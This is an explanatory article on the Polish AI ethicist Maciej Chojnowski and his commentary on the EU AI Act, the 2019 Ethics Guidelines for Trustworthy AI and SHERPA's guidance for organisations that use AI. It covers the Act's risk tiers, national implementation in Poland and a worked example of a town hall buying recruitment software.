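# Maciej Chojnowski on the EU AI Act and its implementation in Poland

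## Who Maciej Chojnowski is and what the AI Act does

Maciej Chojnowski is a Polish writer on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the Centre for Ethics of Technology (CET), a think tank at the Humanites Institute in Warsaw. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It prohibits a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others and leaves most alone. Chojnowski is mainly interested in how the Act relates to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019, and in what happens to those guidelines once organisations have a law to comply with. He has written little about what the Act's individual articles require.

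### Career

The fullest account of Chojnowski's career is the author's note in *Jak używać sztucznej inteligencji zgodnie z wytycznymi Komisji Europejskiej w zakresie etyki* (2025), a guide to using AI in line with the European Commission's ethics guidelines. He edited the guide and wrote part of it. It was produced by the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji, GRAI) at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The group's outside experts work unpaid, according to the ministry's news page on gov.pl.

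Chojnowski used to edit sztucznainteligencja.org.pl, where he covered the ethics and law of AI. According to the guide, it was the first non-commercial portal on AI and digital technology. He interviewed Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, for the portal and asked him why the digital era needs a new philosophical framework. Floridi's ideas reappear in Chojnowski's later work. Chojnowski also worked at ICM, the University of Warsaw's supercomputing centre, where he promoted high-performance computing and helped create Otwarta Nauka, a site that popularises open access to data and research.

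He is programme director of CET. The centre aims to support the responsible development and use of technology among its makers and users, according to *Dr D. Kaczorowska-Spychalska w międzynarodowej radzie CET*, a University of Lodz notice about an academic who joined the centre's programme council. In June 2022 CET held a conference on what AI ethics needs besides principles, with Paul Nemitz of the European Commission among the speakers. Chojnowski's book, *Etyka sztucznej inteligencji. Wprowadzenie* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. An Introduction"), is a synthesis of work on responsible AI for general readers, and the first in Polish according to the author's note.

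Within GRAI he chaired the work on the guide in the subgroup for ethics and law, and he runs a project on Ethics by Design, a method for building ethical requirements into each stage of AI development. He also sits on Technical Committee 338, the AI committee of the Polish standards body PKN. All these roles are as of January 2025, and some may have changed since. The note gives no year for the book.

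Chojnowski writes as an ethicist and populariser, and the note gives no indication that he has legal training. It describes his co-authors Ewelina Bogiel as a lawyer with a banking background, Alicja Kaszuba as an advocate and Marzena Tyl as a legal counsel. Lawyers like them are better placed to judge whether a given product falls under a given article of the Act.

### How the Act came about

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, then negotiated the final wording with the member states' governments in the Council of the EU. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 13 March 2024, during its Strasbourg session of 11–14 March. Rada Unii Europejskiej's *Wniosek dotyczący rozporządzenia Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady ustanawiającego zharmonizowane przepisy* (2024), an information note from the Council's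 secretariat, covers the outcome of that session. Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act. Taking normative imbalances seriously*, date the Council's approval to 21 May. (They write "European Council", which is a different body, made up of heads of state and government.) The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages, starting with the prohibitions on 2 February 2025.

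In GRAI's guide, "the AI Act" may mean the proposal or the final regulation, depending on the chapter. Robert Sroka, a business ethicist who wrote the opening chapter, quotes the 2021 version and covers events only up to the negotiations of 2023. In his chapter on trustworthy AI, Chojnowski treats the Act as finished law and dates its adoption to 13 March 2024, though that is strictly the date of Parliament's vote.

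### Four levels of risk

The Act takes a risk-based approach, imposing heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (the rights in the EU Charter, such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination). *Dlaczego musimy uregulować korzystanie ze sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), a Commission question-and-answer text that Poland's data protection authority (UODO) reprinted in its bulletin, sorts AI systems into four risk levels. A 2026 document from the Council of the European Union (Rada Unii Europejskiej) uses the same four levels.

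- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a short list of practices outright. Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools is one of them, though with an exception for medical and safety purposes, so an airline may monitor a pilot for fatigue. Poland's digital ministry explains the list to the public in a brochure, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zakazane systemy AI*.
- **High risk.** These systems are legal but carry the strictest duties short of a ban. Software that filters job applications is a typical case.
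- **Transparency risk.** Here the main duty is to be open about the machine. People who talk to a chatbot should know that they are doing so, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial.
- **Minimal risk.** Most AI systems belong here, a spam filter for example, and the Act adds no new duties for them. Their makers can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose. The same image-recognition technique could sort holiday photographs with no new duties but count as high-risk inside a medical device. A system can be high-risk because it is a product already covered by EU product law, such as AI-based medical software, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and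 migration. The Commission can update this list without revising the whole Act.

The Act applies to public and private bodies inside and outside the EU if they put an AI system on the EU market or if the system's use affects people there. It exempts research and prototyping before a system goes on sale, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Providers and deployers

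The Act divides the duties for each system between the provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In UODO's recruitment example, the firm that builds a tool for profiling job candidates is the provider, and a bank that buys it is a deployer.

The Act places most obligations on the provider of a high-risk system. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness. If the system or its purpose changes substantially, the provider must repeat the assessment. It must also manage quality and risk for as long as the product is on the market.

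The requirements are broad, and much of the technical detail comes from standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities start by assuming that a system built to it complies, which is called a presumption of conformity. Chojnowski's seat at the Polish standards body is most relevant to the Act here, because Technical Committee 338 is Poland's lead committee for cooperation with the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. The guide does not draw on that work. In the preface he explains that standards are under copyright and that any discussion of them would have been superficial.

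Deployers have fewer duties, but some must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how their use of a high-risk system could affect people's rights, and report the result to a national authority. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those who use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act places this duty on deployers because developers cannot foresee every risk to rights, as some become clear only once it is known where and on whom the system is used. Chojnowski makes a similar point about ethics in his second chapter, where he argues that organisations that only use AI need different guidance from those that build it.

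### General-purpose models

The Act's risk scale depends on a system's purpose, so it is hard to apply to large generative models, which have no single purpose. They can write code, summarise contracts or answer patients' questions, and one model may be used in hundreds of other companies' products. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and these rules bind the model's provider whatever its customers later build.

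Every such provider must give downstream companies the information they need to make their own systems safe and lawful, and must have a policy for respecting copyright in training. Further rules apply to models with systemic risk, which are so capable or so widely used that a fault in one could spread across many systems or cause a serious accident. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). Because compute is a rough measure of capability, the Commission may move the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models to a current standard, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice drafted with industry, academics and civil society.

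### What the Act leaves to member states

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds Polish companies directly, whereas an EU directive would first require a Polish statute. The Commission and national authorities share enforcement. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and can fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities supervise AI systems, which include nearly everything a bank, a hospital or a town hall would use.

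So each state has to choose its authorities and give them powers. These authorities check systems already on the market, examine possible breaches of fundamental rights and approve plans for testing high-risk systems in real conditions. If an authority does not answer a testing request within 30 days, the request is approved automatically, so an understaffed office could end up approving tests by default.

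Member states also write their own rules on penalties, within limits set by the Act. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Representatives of all 27 member states meet in the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is supposed to ensure that national authorities interpret the Act consistently.

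One openly political choice left to the states is whether to let the police use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition on street cameras. The Act prohibits this, but a state may pass a law that allows it in three situations: in connection with 16 listed serious crimes, in the search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to avert a threat to life or a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must still authorise each use. Police powers can therefore differ considerably between member states.

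In the explanatory memorandum, Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the Polish government presented its bill on AI systems as a way to set up this national supervision. The lower house sent the resulting act, Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), to the Senate in June 2026.

### What Chojnowski has written about the Act

He has published little signed commentary on the Act. The main text is GRAI's guide, which the ministry announced on 31 January 2025. He signed the preface and two chapters, one on the concept of trustworthy AI and one on guidelines for organisations that use AI systems. The other chapters are by Sroka, Kaszuba, Bogiel, Tyl, Iwona Karkliniewska and Anna Kowalska, and may not reflect his views. The guide is also not government policy, and according to its disclaimer, only the experts are responsible for it.

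He says in the preface that the Act is not the guide's main subject because he deliberately chose to focus on the ethical side of trustworthy AI. He explains more clearly why he thinks ethics still has a role alongside law in *Etyka technologii w programie kształcenia akademickiego doby AI*, a lecture he gave for CET on 15 October 2024, about ten weeks after the Act entered into force. In it, Chojnowski (2024) borrows Floridi's distinction between law, which determines what is allowed and forbidden, and ethics, which helps people decide what to do within the law if they want to live in a better world. He presents the AI Act as an example of regulation from above, alongside the codes of ethics that organisations and industries write for themselves.

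Chojnowski's argument depends on what he calls an interactionist view of technology, in which technology is part of society's infrastructure and its designers are responsible for what they build into it. He finds the idea that AI is a neutral tool, like a hammer, inadequate on its own, and he entirely rejects the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. If this interactionist view is right, design decisions that no statute mentions matter a good deal.

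The AI Act addresses only some of the problems Chojnowski lists in his lecture, a list he adapts from the work of the technology ethicist Bernd Stahl. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems deal fairly directly with discriminatory algorithms, opaque models and threats to privacy, and some of its bans cover some forms of manipulation and surveillance. But Chojnowski also lists technological unemployment, the concentration of power and capital in a few companies, digital colonisation and people's shrinking sense of control over their lives. A conformity assessment of a single product will do little about these. One could reply that they are matters for competition, labour or tax law, and so call for more law rather than for ethics. The lecture survives as a set of slides, which do not address this reply.

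The chapter on trustworthy AI is the only one where Chojnowski discusses the adopted Act at any length. He considers it alongside the 2019 guidelines in a few paragraphs.

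## From the 2019 ethics guidelines to the adopted Act

Chojnowski's commentary from the years when the EU was drafting the Act is sparse. In his chapter on trustworthy AI in the 2025 guide by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji (GRAI), he explains how the Act relates to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. At least part of the chapter seems to be older than the guide, since one footnote gives 17 April 2024 as the date he consulted a source, about a month after Parliament voted on the Act and a month before the Council approved it.

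### The drafting years

Chojnowski edited the portal sztucznainteligencja.org.pl, which followed the Commission's plans. Anna Zagórna wrote its 3 February 2020 report on the Commission's coming plan for AI, according to a footnote by Krzysztof Wieczorek in a University of Silesia journal.

Another portal article, "Czy grozi nam odwrót od etyki SI?" ("Are we facing a retreat from AI ethics?"), may be by Chojnowski, but nothing confirms this. *Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish study of AI ethics codes, quotes the article without naming its author. The article warns against leaving AI ethics to technology companies, which had begun to write their own codes, appoint ethics boards and pay for research. People were coming to associate ethical AI with public relations and lobbying. No signed portal article by Chojnowski on the Commission's plans has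 come to light.

Lipińska also took up the subject in Poland. In *Etyka sztucznej inteligencji w dokumentach Unii Europejskiej w latach 2017–2020*, she called for non-commercial research on AI ethics and wanted the law to enforce its findings. She thought deep learning makes AI too unpredictable for risk analysis alone to keep users safe.

In August 2023, GRAI (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji) also published a legal study of the draft, *Analiza związku Aktu w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji z wybranymi obowiązującymi i projektowanymi*. Its criticisms of the draft are not Chojnowski's, because he is not among its twenty listed authors. The lawyer Roman Bieda heads the list, which includes Alicja Kaszuba.

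CET's June 2022 conference is the event from this period that matters most for Chojnowski's later writing. Paul Nemitz of the European Commission argued there that people need to stay critical of every form of power, including power exercised through technology. He advised particular caution about the idea of trusting AI. The known record of these remarks is Chojnowski's own two-line summary, so it is unclear how far Nemitz took the argument.

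The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits Nemitz's worry well. Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax administration wrongly demanded that thousands of parents repay benefits, relying on an AI system that treated the "wrong" nationality as a reason to investigate. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In *Sztuczna inteligencja pod kontrolą*, a report on the draft Act commissioned by the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon, Łuczyn (2022) uses the case to illustrate a common criticism of AI in public administration, that officials can blame the system to avoid responsibility.

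### From rights to requirements

According to Chojnowski, the Guidelines derive four principles from fundamental rights and develop these principles into seven requirements.

The rights come from the EU treaties and the Charter, and five groups of them matter most for trustworthy AI:

- respect for human dignity
- individual freedom
- respect for democracy, justice and the rule of law
- equality, non-discrimination and solidarity
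- citizens' rights

Fundamental rights share a basis in human dignity. Chojnowski thinks they belong to both law and ethics, because people can enforce them in court but they are also tied to the moral status of human beings. Robert Sroka, following the Guidelines, makes the same point in the guide's opening chapter: fundamental rights are part of lawful AI as binding law, and part of ethical AI as moral entitlements that people have simply because they are human. A company can therefore obey every privacy statute and still have further moral obligations concerning people's privacy.

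Chojnowski says much less about the legal half of this claim. He does not work out which duties in the Act protect which right, and lawyers have described the connection in different ways. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* argues that rights in the Act work as legal thresholds and trigger procedures throughout a system's life, which makes them more than aspirations. The lawyers in GRAI's 2023 study were more critical of the draft Act. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, focuses on how data processing affects a person's rights and freedoms. They wrote that the draft Act instead treated a risky AI system as a risky product, put most duties on its provider and limited the duties of its users, in a way that could conflict with the GDPR.

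The four principles are more concrete than the rights, though still abstract:

- **Respect for human autonomy.** People who deal with AI must remain able to make their own decisions and take part in democratic life. At work, AI should support people and not exclude them.
- **Prevention of harm.** This covers the natural environment as well as people. It calls for special care where AI could give one side much more control or information than the other.
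- **Fairness.** Benefits and costs should fall fairly, without bias or discrimination. People also need a way to contest a decision and obtain redress, and the means a system uses should be proportionate to its purpose.
- **Explicability.** A system's abilities and purposes should be open, and those affected by its decisions should be able to get an explanation. How much explanation they need depends on the context, with more in health care than in shopping recommendations.

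Each of the seven requirements corresponds to at least one principle.

| Requirement | Principle behind it | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights; users who can question a result; a person who can intervene or decide not to use the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Protection against attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and the same behaviour under the same conditions |
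| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Protection of the data users generate as well as the original data; data quality checks before training; rules on staff access |
| Transparency | Explicability | Records of data and decisions; explanations suited to the listener; notice that one is dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Early removal of bias from data; accessible design; consultation with affected people throughout the system's life |
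| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Fairness and prevention of harm | Attention to energy use and the supply chain; study of the effects on social relations, institutions and democracy |
| Accountability | Fairness, and a supplement to all the other requirements | Audits, channels for reporting harm, reasoned trade-offs and redress |

The requirements can conflict. For example, making a system more transparent may make it less accurate, and its developers then have to weigh the loss against the system's purpose. The Guidelines allow such compromises as long as they do not violate fundamental rights, but never allow compromises on human dignity. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, work on the system or its use has to stop until someone changes the design.

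### What ethics adds to law

Trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Chojnowski insists that each of these components makes sense only in the context of the other two. The Guidelines deal with ethics and robustness, while he finds the legal component in the AI Act and other harmonised EU rules.

Ethics does two things here that law does not. It lets people consider questions that legislation does not cover yet, or never will, such as the direction technology should take, and it helps to resolve conflicts between values. Chojnowski, following Floridi, gave ethics a similar role in his 2024 lecture. He thinks keeping law and ethics together matters more now that the Act exists, because organisations may settle for formal compliance and lose sight of the wider aim.

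Requiring AI to be "lawful and ethical" gives no guidance when law and ethics conflict. *Kodeksy etyczne* gives the example of a state that orders surveillance of innocent citizens. It credits the Guidelines with noting that legislators may need to review laws that conflict with ethical principles, but criticises them for not saying firmly that people can sometimes have a moral duty to disobey the law. Chojnowski does not discuss the problem. On his reading, a firm would build an unethical system if it obeyed the order and break the law if it refused, so it could not deliver trustworthy AI either way. This may be the right verdict on the system, but it does not help the firm decide whether to obey.

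He also bases his reply to Nemitz on the three-part structure. He concedes that the call for trust in AI is rather idealistic and has drawn objections from experts, some of them close to the EU institutions. But he thinks readers should look at the wider context the concept comes from, and at its parts and how they fit together, rather than dwell on the term itself. He describes the aim as AI that respects democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights, so that citizens can use it without fear that it will systematically wrong them.

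This works better as a defence of the word "trustworthy" than as an answer to Nemitz, whose objection was about power. Someone could accept all seven requirements and still think citizens should be wary of a tax office with a risk-scoring system, because the office has more power over them than they have over it.

The Guidelines contain material for a fuller reply. Audits, appeals and redress are useful precisely to people who do not take a system on trust, and the principle of preventing harm covers unequal control and information. Trustworthy AI could then mean AI that holds up under sceptical inspection, whether or not anyone trusts it. Chojnowski does not spell this out. This reading would also leave open who inspects the system, since the Guidelines allow internal audits for some systems and external ones for others, depending on the use and its effect on fundamental rights.

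### Inconsistencies in the Guidelines

Chojnowski defends the Guidelines but also criticizes them in the chapter's footnotes, mostly for how the parts of the document fit together.

Robustness, for example, is supposed to be a component of trustworthy AI in its own right, on a level with law and ethics. Yet the Guidelines develop it only under the second requirement, technical robustness and safety, which they derive from an ethical principle. This makes robustness subordinate to ethics. Chojnowski suggests as an excuse that safety is far too large a subject for the Guidelines to cover, but he still thinks that mixing the levels makes the document harder to follow and invites the charge of redundancy. The Act adds a further complication by making accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity legal requirements for high-risk systems, so for those systems robustness falls under all three components.

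He finds a similar problem with the four principles. The Guidelines call them "ethical principles" but also "foundations of trustworthy AI", and trustworthy AI includes a legal component. If the principles are purely ethical, it is odd that meeting the requirements derived from them should be enough to achieve trustworthy AI as a whole. Chojnowski prefers to read them as foundations of the entire concept. In support, he notes that the Act's preamble refers to the Guidelines and describes all seven requirements. He admits that the gap could have a simpler explanation, namely that the Guidelines do not deal with law.

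In a footnote, Chojnowski examines an example the Guidelines use to show that principles can clash. Predicting crime serves the prevention of harm, but the surveillance it requires violates autonomy and privacy. He asks what "prevent harm" must mean for this clash to arise. If it means only that an AI system must not cause harm, it gives the police no reason to deploy one. It supports crime prediction only if it also recommends beneficial uses of AI. The Guidelines' description of the principles suggests the narrower meaning, but their example depends on the broader one, and the text does not settle which is correct.

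On the narrow reading, the principles only limit projects chosen for other reasons. On the broad reading, they can also count in favour of a project, so a police force could cite an ethical principle as a reason for more surveillance, though it would still have to respect the other principles.

### Recital 27 and its limits

Recital 27 in the Act's preamble lists the seven requirements from the Guidelines and encourages people to follow them, but it calls them "principles". Chojnowski notes that this could mislead, because the Guidelines use that word for four more general ideas. He does not expect any real misunderstanding, since the recital briefly describes each requirement. This seems right, because someone who looks up the "principles" in the Guidelines and finds the wrong list will soon notice that the descriptions don't match.

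In April 2019 the Commission wrote that ethics was an integral part of AI development, not a luxury or an extra. Chojnowski takes the recital as proof that this vision is still current. He also notes that many of the guidelines' requirements coincide with those in the Act, and he calls the two documents complementary.

The recital is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it does not impose duties of its own, and recital 27 describes the seven principles as non-binding. It encourages their use in voluntary codes of conduct, best practices and standards. A provider that ignores the principles breaks the Act only if it also breaks one of the articles.

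GRAI's 2023 study of the draft found inconsistencies between its recitals and articles. According to recital 41 of the 2021 draft, the regulation was not to be read as a legal basis for processing personal data. But Article 10(5) allowed providers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, and Article 54 allowed the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new systems. Recital 72 also said that authorities should take a firm's conduct in a sandbox into account when deciding on fines, but the study found no corresponding article.

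The claim that the Act and the Guidelines complement each other is more convincing when one compares their contents. The Guidelines' requirements on human oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency all have binding counterparts in the Act, though mainly for high-risk systems, whereas the Guidelines apply to AI in general. The Guidelines also include recommendations that the Act mostly leaves voluntary. Łuczyn notes that the draft dealt with ecological design through voluntary codes, and the final Act largely does the same. The Act also contains no general duty to consult the people a system will affect. The Guidelines therefore add to the Act, but unlike the Act, they carry no fines.

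### Disputes over rights in the draft

There is no known dated statement by Chojnowski on the Act's risk tiers or the Article 5 bans. Others in Poland debated both while the law was still a draft, and their disputes are a useful test of how far his principles settle actual cases.

The 2021 draft prohibited four kinds of practice: harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Łuczyn reports that EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups to which Panoptykon belongs, wanted a broader ban on biometric identification and new bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction. Business groups wanted narrower and more precise definitions. Ecommerce Europe, for instance, asked for confirmation that the ban on subliminal techniques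 would not cover marketing and personalisation.

The civil society groups got part of what they wanted. Besides the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, UODO's list of prohibitions in the final Act includes collecting facial images from the internet or CCTV to build databases, and using biometric categorisation to infer a person's race, political views, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The Act kept the exceptions for live identification by police. Article 5 bans predicting whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits, which leaves other forms of crime prediction legal.

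Legislators had to decide which forms of prediction to ban, because the Guidelines could not have produced this compromise by themselves. The Guidelines identify the clash between preventing harm and respecting autonomy. According to Chojnowski, people facing that clash should avoid arbitrary choices and follow the rules of ethical reasoning, but EDRi and a police force could both claim to be doing so.

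The Guidelines call for impact assessments more widely than the Act does. EDRi wanted every organisation that uses a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Polish organisation Moje Państwo signed an open letter, *The AI Act must protect the rule of law*, which supported Parliament's amendments on the subject and called for assessments of all high-risk systems, with the findings open to public scrutiny. The final Act limits the duty to some deployers, but the first requirement in Chojnowski's list calls for a rights assessment without that restriction. A private employer that buys recruitment software could therefore fall short of the Guidelines by not carrying out an assessment, even if the Act does not require one.

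Panoptykon also objected that, under the draft, people would know when they were talking to a chatbot but not necessarily when AI had rejected their job application. Without that knowledge they could hardly defend their rights. EDRi's members wanted a right to an understandable explanation of important decisions and a way to complain to the supervisory authority. In the final Act, Article 85 allows complaints to market surveillance authorities, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Explicability and redress, which Chojnowski presents as ethical requirements, have partly become law.

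Human oversight was harder to define. In 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council proposed that a system should count as high-risk only if it made decisions without human supervision. Łuczyn pointed out that firms could then artificially lower a system's risk level by having someone formally approve its results. He saw a similar weakness in the GDPR, where, on a narrow interpretation, the right to an explanation of an automated decision no longer applies once a person is involved, even if that person only confirms the algorithm's decision. Under the Guidelines, formal approval is not enough, because users must have the information and tools to judge a system's results for themselves and to challenge them.

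## What he asks of organisations beyond formal compliance

Chojnowski's main warning about the adopted Act is that formal compliance may obscure the wider aim of trustworthy AI. Formal compliance means meeting the letter of a rule, for instance by ticking off a checklist, without regard to its purpose. The warning is a single sentence in the guide by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji.

This was a prediction, since even the Act's prohibitions had yet to take effect when the guide came out, and Chojnowski gives no example of a firm that had complied only on paper. One reason he gives is that the right answer depends on context. The Ethics Guidelines warn against mechanical box-ticking and call for ethical reasoning about each case. Another is that the requirements of trustworthy AI are too abstract for a design team to apply directly, so somebody has to turn them into tasks, a step known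 as operationalisation.

He also argues that organisations must keep reviewing their systems against the requirements at regular intervals, including after deployment, and that both makers and operators should expect to change their systems over time. The Act also places continuing duties on providers, but it requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial change. Chojnowski wants reviews even when nobody has changed the system, which makes sense because the people it affects and the habits of its users can still change.

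### Four dimensions of AI governance

In his October 2024 lecture, Chojnowski placed the Act within a larger scheme that CET is developing. He defines AI governance as all the people, institutions, processes and tools involved in managing AI, from international bodies down to individuals, and gives it four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Institutionalisation | Rules at international, national, sector or company level, whether imposed from above or self-imposed | Governments, regulators, industry bodies, boards and managers |
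| Operationalisation and contextualisation | Carrying out the requirements in a particular project and setting, with methods such as Ethics by Design or ISO standards | Project managers, programmers, suppliers, boards, and all employees who use AI |
| Integration | Connecting this work with other efforts, such as cybersecurity or the wellbeing of people and nature | Governments, regulators, industry bodies, boards and managers |
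| Internalisation and coherence | Moving from purely formal thinking about procedures to real acceptance of the declared values | The whole organisation, especially its leaders |

The AI Act belongs to the first dimension. An organisation that stops there has rules but may have no one who knows how to apply them to a given project. The fourth dimension is his direct response to formal compliance.

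He does not think good intentions can replace rules. He told his academic audience that codes on their own are superficial, that moral sensitivity without theory or codes is ignorance, and that people who can spot a problem but cannot solve it at work are incompetent. He wants programmers to treat ethical virtues as professional skills.

Internalisation is the hardest of the four to check. An inspector can read a policy or a test report, but a firm that has only learned to talk about its values may produce the same documents as one that has absorbed them. The lecture slides give no way to tell the two apart.

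### Guidance for developers and for users

Two chapters of the guide deal with putting ethics into practice. Anna Kowalska's chapter covers Ethics by Design, a method for teams that build AI. It comes from the EU research project SIENNA and has five levels, each more concrete than the last. A team starts from a value such as fairness and derives a condition from it, for example that the system must show no racial bias. It turns the condition into a guideline for a particular stage of the work, such as testing the data for bias when collecting it and correcting it before use. The team then fits the guideline to its own development method and chooses tools. Kowalska goes through six stages, from setting objectives to testing, and admits that ethicists still need to work closely with engineers to settle the details. She would like more specific instructions for projects that use images, text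 or tables.

Chojnowski's own chapter is about organisations that use AI. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot redesign the system's architecture, but it can choose the supplier, train the staff and decide when to switch the system off. *Guidelines for the Ethical Use of AI and Big Data Systems* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues), written as part of another EU project, SHERPA, sets out 72 requirements for such organisations. Chojnowski coined the term "Ethically aligned Implementation" for this approach. SHERPA has guidance for developers too. *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems* (Brey, Macnish and Ryan, 2020) also takes an Ethics by Design approach, so the contrast is between users and developers more than between the two projects.

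SHERPA starts from seven high-level requirements, which largely match those of the Ethics Guidelines. It adds liberty and dignity to human agency in the first requirement and moves human oversight to accountability. Each requirement has three to five sub-requirements. Those for fairness, for instance, are reducing bias, avoiding discrimination and involving the people affected.

The second part of the structure is a model of how organisations run their IT, which SHERPA adapted from two widely used management frameworks, COBIT and ITIL. It separates strategy, the job of the board, from management, the job of executives, and divides management into five stages. Nine general requirements cover the whole model:

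| Area or stage | Requirements | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (board) | 1 | Order the adoption of ethics guidelines and appoint an "ethics leader" at each level |
| Management strategy | 2–4 | Write ethical duties into job descriptions, train staff, adjust risk and data management |
| Acquisition and design | 5, 5a–5e | Test the purpose of the system, compare suppliers, consult those affected |
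| Deployment and implementation | 6, 6a–6e | Build ethics into operating plans and user training |
| Service operation | 7 | Follow the procedures and take doubtful cases to senior staff |
| Monitoring, evaluation and improvement | 8–9 | Measure compliance with the guidelines and choose competent auditors |

The operational requirements then combine the two parts by assigning tasks under each sub-requirement to particular stages. SHERPA's introductory page, *Guidelines for Ethical Development and Use of SIS*, uses bias as an example. Telling an organisation that AI should be unbiased doesn't give it a specific task, such as setting up a channel for reporting suspected bias during deployment.

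Chojnowski counts 9 general requirements and 62 operational ones but gives the total as 72. There are actually 63 operational requirements, numbered 10 to 72. He also assigns requirements 10, 58 and 59 to all five management stages, while Brey and colleagues assign each to four at most. These slips don't affect his account of the structure, but for planning a project, Brey and colleagues' original is the more reliable source for the stages.

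The original is inconsistent about redress for people harmed by a system. Its overview assigns redress to both deployment and operation, but requirement 70 mentions only deployment. Chojnowski criticises the document for using the word "requirement" in three different senses, but he considers the approach sound and useful. He concedes that matching requirements to stages takes more work than in Ethics by Design, but thinks the extra work may be a benefit because it makes an organisation think about its own needs.

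That is plausible for a team with time to think. But ten of the 72 requirements call for some kind of "culture", such as one of shared responsibility for data, and a busy manager can tick these off as easily as the others.

### A hypothetical case: ranking job applicants

Suppose a Polish town hall wants to buy a ready-made system that ranks job applicants. Chojnowski does not discuss a case like this because he deliberately leaves the content of the final requirements out of his chapter. The requirements on bias (45a to 49) and on human oversight (71 and 72) show what his advice would involve in practice.

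As part of its management strategy, the town hall decides who will be in charge of the system and when that person can step in (72) before it looks at products. It also plans how to avoid introducing bias through its input data (45b) and how to divide the work between the software and the recruiters (49). If the personnel manager can overrule a ranking, that power should be included in the manager's job description.

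Most of the work on bias comes at the acquisition stage. Under requirement 45a, the town hall examines whether the training data represent the people likely to apply, and tests the system on particular groups. Brey and colleagues use hiring as an example, because selection criteria may include characteristics more typical of one gender or ethnic group. A model trained on past appointees, most of them men, could favour men even without using gender as a criterion. If the supplier will not reveal enough to check this, the town hall can look for another. It also considers what else officials might use the system for, such as choosing whom to dismiss (47), and builds in safeguards against over-reliance before it buys (71). Requirement 41, on trade-offs, treats accuracy and explainability as similarly important in recruitment, so a system that ranks candidates slightly more accurately but in a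 way nobody can explain would be a poor purchase.

During deployment, the town hall sets up a way for applicants and staff to report suspected bias, and tells them how the algorithm may affect people (46). It checks whether the system can give different results under the same conditions, explains any variation to the recruiters (48), and trains them not to trust the ranking too much (49, 71).

**Operation and monitoring.** Only requirements 49 and 72 apply to daily operation. They require that recruiters keep real control and that someone can respond when things go wrong. Requirements 47 and 71 apply again at the monitoring stage.

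None of these requirements clearly obliges the town hall to check, a year later, whether the system has been putting women or older applicants at the bottom of the list. The full bias assessment in 45a comes before purchase. General requirement 9 calls for audit controls that show how the system identifies potential discrimination, which helps, but an office that followed the bias section literally could miss the problem. Chojnowski's demand for repeated reviews is stricter than the requirements he recommends, and the town hall would do well to follow him and repeat the 45a tests on its own results.

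### What the Act requires of the same office

Recital 13 in the Polish text of the Act, Parlament Europejski i Rada's *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), counts public authorities among deployers. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so Articles 26 and 27 apply to the town hall. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 26 obliges it to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
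- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them

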